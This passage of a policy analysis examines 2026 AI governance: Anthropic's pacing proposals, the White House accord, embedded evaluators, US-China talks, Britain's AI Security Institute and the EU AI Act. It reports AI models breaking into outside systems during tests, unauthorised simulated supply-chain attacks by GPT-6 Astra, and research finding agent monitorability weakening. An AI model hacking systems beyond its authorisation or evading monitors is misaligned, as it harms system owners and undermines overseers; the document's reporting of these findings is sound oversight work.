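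An October article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. Fortune wrote that the administration had restricted and selectively released frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and the government now could, but without the independent tests or the protection against arbitrary decisions. An essay is very unlikely to have produced an export order in two days, so the order is poor evidence that officials were listening to Amodei. Anthropic's lead did affect the agenda, because Mythos Preview alarmed people who had been content to leave AI alone. The lead also made Anthropic the first company subject to the new controls.

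### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's models had attacked another company during a test that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

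His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

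*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington and that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Most of these responses contained no commitments, but *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman as calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promising that OpenAI would do the same.

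David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the law requires banks to accept supervisors and backs this with heavy fines. He thought a closer comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also argued that evaluators who earned far less than the company employees they worked beside would eventually apply for jobs at the company. These are serious objections to relying on embedded evaluators alone. They are weaker objections to having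 embedded evaluators at all, since the alternative in September 2026 was to have no outsiders working inside the companies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text whose title uses the president's preferred name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier models run on.

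webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company must set up "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it was not meant to enter
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
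- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

Listed American companies already check their accounts with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. The accord applies the same arrangement to AI models, so it may owe as much to ordinary corporate practice as to Amodei's essay. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also note that the companies that signed were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

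Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would keep watch. But Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal duties. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described the accord to journalists as only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord asked nothing of the government and did not mention slowing down.

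### What the evaluators were allowed to do

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR had started work. METR, the non-profit that first proposed safety frameworks, had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace in its offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive details. It also works, on more limited terms, with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

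OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Amodei's proposal | White House accord | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
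|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Embedded in every frontier company | An auditor or evaluator for each company | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Access | Ongoing and employee-like | Not specified | Employee-like | Within an agreed scope |
| Who hears the results | Evaluators report incidents | A committee of the company's board | The public, after any redactions | The public, after any redactions or delay |
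| Limits on the rate of progress | Yes, agreed between companies | None | None | None |
| Legal force | Governments should require evaluators | None | None | None |

All three later texts include outside scrutiny, though in the accord it is only an audit of unspecified depth whose results can stay inside the company. Common safety standards were reduced to a promise to hold meetings. The limits on the rate of progress, which had been the purpose of Amodei's plan, disappeared, as did the legal requirement, apart from a remark that legislation might make sense one day. The accord added a board committee with a duty to see that problems are fixed, which was not among Amodei's three steps.

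METR published its first big report under the new arrangement three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which hardly any outsider could have studied before. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

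That is a respectable reason for a company that wants AI progress to slow down, and it also protects Anthropic's lead. METR had kept the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers are still somewhat in the position of the ISO delegates whom the NSA asked to trust Simon and Speck, although here someone outside the company has seen the evidence. How reassuring that is depends on METR's independence, which some critics doubt. Karpf quotes one, the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

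### Why the companies agreed in September

Three other pressures were pushing the companies in the same direction, and each could explain much of what happened without giving Anthropic any credit.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had accessed outside systems they were not supposed to. Amodei named the OpenAI incident as one of his two reasons for writing, and the accord's line about models that hack in unintended ways is clearly a response to these cases. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

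The companies' staff were also worried, and had used the phrase "pace the frontier" before Amodei did. In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier to sign. Mowshowitz reports 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An early count found 546 from Anthropic, about a tenth of its staff, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Shortly before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that the technology threatened humanity.

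The coming election also put pressure on the companies. Berkowitz points out that Congress was 51 days from the midterms, that voters disliked data centres, and that legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to do something about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. A voluntary audit looks like a light burden for a company facing such pressure. Berkowitz suggests that a public show of caution may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

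These pressures probably explain why the companies were ready to agree to something in September. Altman said slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so Amodei did not have to introduce him to the idea. The accord's vague wording would also have suited a White House that wanted to look active before an election without regulating anyone.

They don't explain the embedded evaluators as well. A frightened company can look responsible in many ways, and letting outsiders work inside it is one of the less comfortable ones. Altman accepted Amodei's version of the idea, in nearly the same words, two and a half hours after the essay appeared, and OpenAI had assessors in place two months later. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a leading company can change what a rival does. But METR had asked developers in 2023 to let outsiders check their work, and it was let in only after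 a leading company offered access and a crisis made it hard for others not to do the same.

It is harder to say how much of this depended on having the best models. Anthropic's prominence surely helped, since three of its most powerful competitors would not have replied within a day to a proposal from a company with no frontier models. An offer to be inspected also means little unless the company has something worth inspecting. But OpenAI's models were about as good as Anthropic's, and nothing in the exchange suggests that Altman would have ignored the idea if Claude had been a few months further behind.

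### The training delay

On 30 November, just after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five elements were risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The last two restored what the accord had left out. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that complying with a new law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits, which counts against the charge that it only supports rules in its own favour.

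Anthropic had also begun to slow down on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its work on making the model behave as intended, and it would wait longer if necessary. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also said it would hold each new frontier model for 14 days before using it for research into more capable ones, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

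The six-week delay was a bigger sacrifice than letting in six people from METR. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also been publicly traded for less than two weeks, and its new shareholders presumably did not want a delay.

By 5 December no other leading developer was known to have announced a matching delay. OpenAI had arguably acted earlier. It halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and the next day Altman told CNBC that pacing sometimes meant "not training a model". Rugaber and colleagues, who quote him, do not say which models he meant or how long OpenAI had waited, so outsiders could not compare the two delays. Five days is also too short to judge whether rivals will follow. But in September Altman took only a couple of hours to promise evaluators, a step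 that would not make OpenAI lose its place in the race.

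## The United States and China in international AI talks

The third step in Amodei's plan for slowing AI was an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, which in practice means the United States and China. The United States has been ahead in AI the whole time, so if a lead gives a country a say in global safety rules, there should be evidence of it in American diplomacy.

### How far behind China is

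Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

The gap looks smaller in hacking. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Both Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers.

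Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding, the visible part of websites and apps. The headline was premature, because in December Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still trailed the best closed American models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It had, however, needed only 93 days to reach the level of one closed American model. All these figures are rough. CAISI, for example, based its first estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks. The comparisons also leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

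The American position in chips is more secure. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Washington restricts exports of the chips and has persuaded the Dutch government to restrict the machines. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy is the second-tier H200, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad.

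Chip controls make the United States a gatekeeper, but unlike Apple, it has not used that position to impose a safety rule. It has not publicly offered China better chips in return for safety tests or limits on dangerous models, so China has no rule it could follow to get them. The controls are meant to protect the American lead rather than to get a safety norm adopted.

### What the United States wrote, signed and refused

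Under President Biden, the United States wrote some of the first international texts on AI. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. More than fifty states endorsed an American declaration on the military use of AI, though China did not. The United States shaped the wording of both texts, but neither is binding, and the resolution leaves out military uses. Both also met little resistance, as radio spectrum rules did before the 1970s.

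In September 2024 the United States also signed a treaty on AI and human rights drawn up by the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states. American negotiators had pushed to exempt private companies, and their influence weakened the treaty. The final text lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, which leaves a large gap because they build most AI.

The Trump administration mostly refused to sign international AI declarations. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry. The other countries adopted the declaration without the United States, though it would not have limited frontier models even with an American signature.

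White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The following February, the United States voted against the list of members for the UN's new scientific panel on AI and lost by 117 votes to 2, joined only by Paraguay. That month it endorsed a voluntary declaration at a summit in Delhi. But both it and China declined to sign a statement on military AI that 35 countries supported at a conference in Spain.

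In November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and added that "we won't allow that to happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The United States can't stop a panel or a declaration, since a majority can go ahead without it. It has much more power to block limits on frontier models, because it is what Finnemore and Sikkink call a critical state for that kind of rule.

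American models were ahead both when the United States sponsored resolutions and when it voted against a panel. The policy changed because a different president took office. The lead may have made other countries more willing to listen, but it did not determine whether the American government sought safety rules or tried to prevent them.

### China's proposals abroad and rules at home

China has put more effort into institutions. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan to win the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. A host country can influence what an organisation discusses. China also promised developing countries a larger part in AI and its governance. At the same conference a year later, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards, according to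 EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

China had already got an AI resolution through the UN General Assembly in July 2024. It called for helping poorer countries build up their ability to use AI. It passed without a vote, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. China had weaker models than the United States, but its resolution had slightly more sponsors than the American one four months earlier. A country can win support from most of the UN's members by offering them help, even if it doesn't have the best models.

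China is also selective about the limits it accepts. McBride and Thierer (2025) point out in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that it refused both the statement in Spain and a non-binding blueprint from an earlier conference on military AI. Both leading countries therefore avoid commitments about their armed forces, whatever they say about cooperation in general.

China has had binding domestic rules for chatbots since August 2023. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, and since September 2025 it has had to label AI-generated content. This gives Chinese officials more power over a launch than American officials had before 2026. But the tests focus on political content, discrimination and privacy, and cover help with weapons or hacking much less. The chatbot rules don't apply to services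 that are unavailable to the public in China, so a company in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model doesn't have to follow them.

### Models that anyone can download

China's largest effect on how other countries use AI may come from its products, since much research and industry abroad already builds on Qwen and DeepSeek. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy, from manufacturing to health care, rather than build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual work. Cheap models that are a few months old can work well for such widespread use. The Chinese model Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than one of Anthropic's flagship models and finished ahead of it in a ranking of text answers, according to Axios.

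Popular models can set defaults that no treaty covers. Programmers build tools around these models, researchers use them as the starting point for their own, and users get the developer's choices about what a model will and won't discuss. In an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI found that the company's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models, and warned that censorship and security flaws could put users at risk.

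Safety measures spread less well than these other choices. CAISI found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of comparable American models. Stronger safeguards would not have solved the problem, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around them. The developer also can't recall copies that people already have or attach new conditions to them. A company that publishes its weights may gain a market lead, but it gives up the power to refuse that made Apple so influential.

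Open release strongly affects other people's rules. Suppose that governments agreed to let only vetted organisations use models above a certain level of hacking ability. If an open-weight model reached that level six months later, the rule would have delayed wider access by six months and achieved little else. Brazil's government had a similar problem with smuggled soya. Moonshot can have this effect without joining any negotiation or having the best model, as long as its model is good enough to do the damage.

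Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, though Meta did much to popularise them from 2023 and other American companies publish them too. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A safety rule that did not cover open-weight models would miss much of what worries governments.

### The channel for AI incidents

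The two governments agreed to talk about AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, days before Xi's return visit, Bessent proposed that each side warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

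The two governments adopted the idea at their summit within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" and China writes "AI". The governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another meeting due in November, and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

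The United States had put the subject on the agenda and obtained much of the wording it wanted, so it did influence the text. But the text requires very little. It doesn't limit what either country may build or release, and the published statements don't define what counts as an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

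The United States had also kept chip controls, the issue China most wanted to reopen, out of the September talks. That made an agreement easier to reach but left the United States with nothing to trade for a more demanding rule. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

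Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders met for an hour. China's account says both men called for cooperation on AI but describes no specific safety mechanism. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If China interprets this understanding the same way, it is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has explained how either country would check that the other was complying.

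### Did being near the frontier get China into the talks?

Both governments describe the talks as a matter for the leaders in AI. Bessent called them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", and the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In May Bessent said that China was willing to have useful discussions because the United States was ahead, and he doubted the same talks would happen if China had such a lead.

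He may be right, but the two countries also have the world's largest economies, powerful armed forces and nuclear weapons. They would have reason to discuss a dangerous new technology even if one were two years behind. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before Chinese models had attracted much attention abroad. France has a leading AI company in Mistral, and Britain hosts much of Google DeepMind's research, but neither takes part in the talks.

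When the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear warheads, but it had enough to make a misunderstanding catastrophic. A channel for AI incidents likewise needs to include anyone who could cause a serious one. China clearly meets that standard, which is lower than matching the best models. A smaller country that built a model as good as China's might also get a hotline, but it would lack the other reasons the United States has for listening to China.

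### The case for a leader refusing limits

McBride and Thierer argue that the United States would be foolish to accept any binding limits on its AI. In their view, many countries that want international rules are trying to "hamstring" American AI because they can't match it. They expect that authoritarian governments would sign and then cheat, while the United States would lose its lead by complying. They accept that countries should talk about safety, but they think American leadership protects the world better than a treaty would.

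This argument is strongest on verification, because checking compliance could require access to models, data and code that companies and armies want to keep secret. It also explains why a lead can make a country less interested in common rules, as Krasner found in broadcasting. A government that expects to win has little reason to accept limits on itself and will suspect the motives of those who propose them. A Chinese official, in turn, could easily see an American safety proposal as an attempt to keep China behind, especially while Washington refuses to discuss chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already saw the November chip restrictions as a threat to the improvement in relations.

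The argument is weaker on the danger of having no rules. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025, when they could still cite research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new threats from biological and similar weapons. They did not have to deal with the break-ins of 2026 or with open-weight models a few months behind the best. Bessent now says that American companies must stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. A lead helps defenders find and fix weaknesses first, but nobody can withdraw a model that attackers have already downloaded. An agreement with China on what developers may release might prevent attackers from getting the next one.

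## Britain, the European Union and the United Nations on AI safety

Britain and the European Union take no part in the AI talks between Washington and Beijing, and neither has a company of its own whose models match the best American ones. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google. Britain has still tried to influence safety rules by hosting meetings and testing companies' models, and the Union by regulating what companies may sell to its 450 million people. The United Nations has no market to regulate, but nearly every country is a member.

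### The Bletchley summit

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited governments, scientists and AI companies to Bletchley Park. Quartz listed the results: a declaration committing countries to tackle the biggest threats from AI, a deal to vet companies' models before release, and a plan for a global panel of experts. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration, as did the European Union.

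The choice of subject mattered more than the wording. Many officials still thought of AI policy as a matter of privacy, bias and jobs, but Sunak got them to spend two days on the dangers of frontier models. The United States also acted on the subject itself. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American testing institute while in London for it.

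Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues found the results of that autumn's meetings far too small for the dangers politicians had described. Governments had warned of a turning point in history, then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch institutes. That criticism fairly describes Bletchley itself, but the summit also began the series of meetings that led to the Seoul commitments.

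The panel of experts went on to write the *International AI Safety Report*. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI and works for none of the leading companies. Nearly a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report sums up the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, but recommends no policies. Its main use is to give officials a description of the risks that doesn't come from a company selling AI.

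### The AI Security Institute

Britain founded its testing body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies that had agreed at Bletchley to let the institute test models before release had still not done so. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave it regular access, partly because they got skilled testing in return. The institute can draw on the knowledge of Britain's intelligence agencies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also credits it with attracting technical staff despite paying less than industry.

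The institute still has no legal right to see anything. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents. Such cooperation also does not oblige a company to act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a release.

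The institute's published findings have become more alarming. In September 2026 it reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release. The testers gave the model a hacking exercise and used another AI model to simulate everything it touched, so no real system was at risk. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. These included supply-chain attacks, in which a hacker tampers with software that other people will install. The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour to see what the model would attempt.

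On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy had stronger security than the network a model first beat in April, and no deliberately planted weakness like the one in that easier network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The models' safeguards were off again and no defenders were trying to stop them, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do against an alert company.

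A day later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on whether people can still catch an AI agent that misbehaves. Developers increasingly use a second model to read an agent's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. The institute's researchers have tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible in each new model they test. Many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

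### Has a company changed a release because of it?

Companies have changed their safeguards after testing by the institute. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had fixed weaknesses that the institute's testers had found in their protections against misuse. Anthropic redesigned part of its system after the testers found a general method of getting past it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that testing before release has found dozens of vulnerabilities.

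It's much harder to find a company that cancelled or delayed a model because of the institute. The best candidate is the model that OpenAI held back on 28 September, which *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) identifies as GPT-6.1 Astra. The institute published findings the same day, but they were about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, and the shared date is poor evidence that they led OpenAI to hold back the later model.

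The British government reacted faster than the companies. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the design of the networks, told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. So far the institute has been better at warning those a model might harm than at restraining its developers.

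Britain's institute may have more lasting influence through its tools. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, its free software for testing AI models. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. If most evaluators write their tests in the same software, Britain will have some say in what counts as a proper test, just as Lindqvist's battery determined what every charger maker assumed. Inspect can become a default without Britain building a model, though it doesn't set how good a result has to be.

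In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October, the AI Security Institute (2026) set out the practices it thought developers most urgently needed and offered to help write them. It hopes these will later inform formal standards. It said it was not seeking to "mandate requirements", which it had no power to do.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four proposed parts. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.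 Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The technology must serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact has no force because nobody has agreed to it and it has no text to sign. The institute has promised to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The British summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham said waiting until then would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Meanwhile, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, much as Sunak had done three years earlier.

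At the G20 summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI and said that humans must always remain responsible for decisions. Deccan Herald noted that this went against the Trump administration's position. Trump did not attend the summit.

In September 2026, when the United States led the G20, it got all the members to back its preference for existing regulators over new ones. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that even China and Russia gave their full support. This success is so far only in the text, and many governments had little wish to create new agencies anyway. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) adds that major differences over oversight and safety remain. Burnham's compact could fit within the American framework, because an existing regulator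 can also demand incident reports, but he will need the agreement of governments that have just endorsed light-touch regulation.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no rules for general models. The European Parliament and the member states added some, and the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, made regulating these models urgent. OpenAI changed Europe's agenda by selling a product, as Anthropic later changed Washington's with Mythos Preview.

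In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties for general-purpose AI models in the EU's draft AI Act with self-regulation. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that both governments hoped would catch up with American developers. The final law, which took effect in August 2024, was a compromise. Developers of any general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for models they give away. Much heavier duties apply only to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

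Those developers must test their models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce any risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises them and can demand information, test a model itself and require a company to withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

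The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A chip that performed a quadrillion operations every second would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, so developers use thousands of chips at once. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than one would expect from the amount of computing used.

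The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to calculate before the model is tested, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of word fragments it learns from, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about a third of the threshold, yet V3 was the basis for R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the stricter class if it is as capable as those above it, but only after someone has identified it.

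### The code of practice

The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate test or safeguard, so the AI Office asked independent experts to write a code of practice. Bengio helped lead the work, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups took part. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it gives developers a recognised way to show that they obey the law.

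The code's chapter on safety resembles the companies' own safety frameworks. Each signatory must write such a framework and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. In this case the leading companies clearly did influence a legal text, because they had already shown that such frameworks were workable. As under California's law, each company still sets its own thresholds.

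But the experts added requirements that not all the companies had adopted on their own. A developer must send the AI Office a report on each model at release, normally bring in outside evaluators, and report the most serious incidents within days. It must also examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. In April 2025 OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework, saying it would handle the problem in other ways. Three months later the code required signatories to assess manipulation, and OpenAI signed. In September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. It may have planned to do so anyway, but OpenAI's signature is good evidence that a regulator with no leading AI company in its jurisdiction can get one to assess a risk it had recently dropped.

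Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were also on the list of signatories that the Commission published that August. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the main Chinese developers was on the list. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law and find another way to show that it complies.

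### Delays and enforcement

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission to pause much of the Act for two years. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months.

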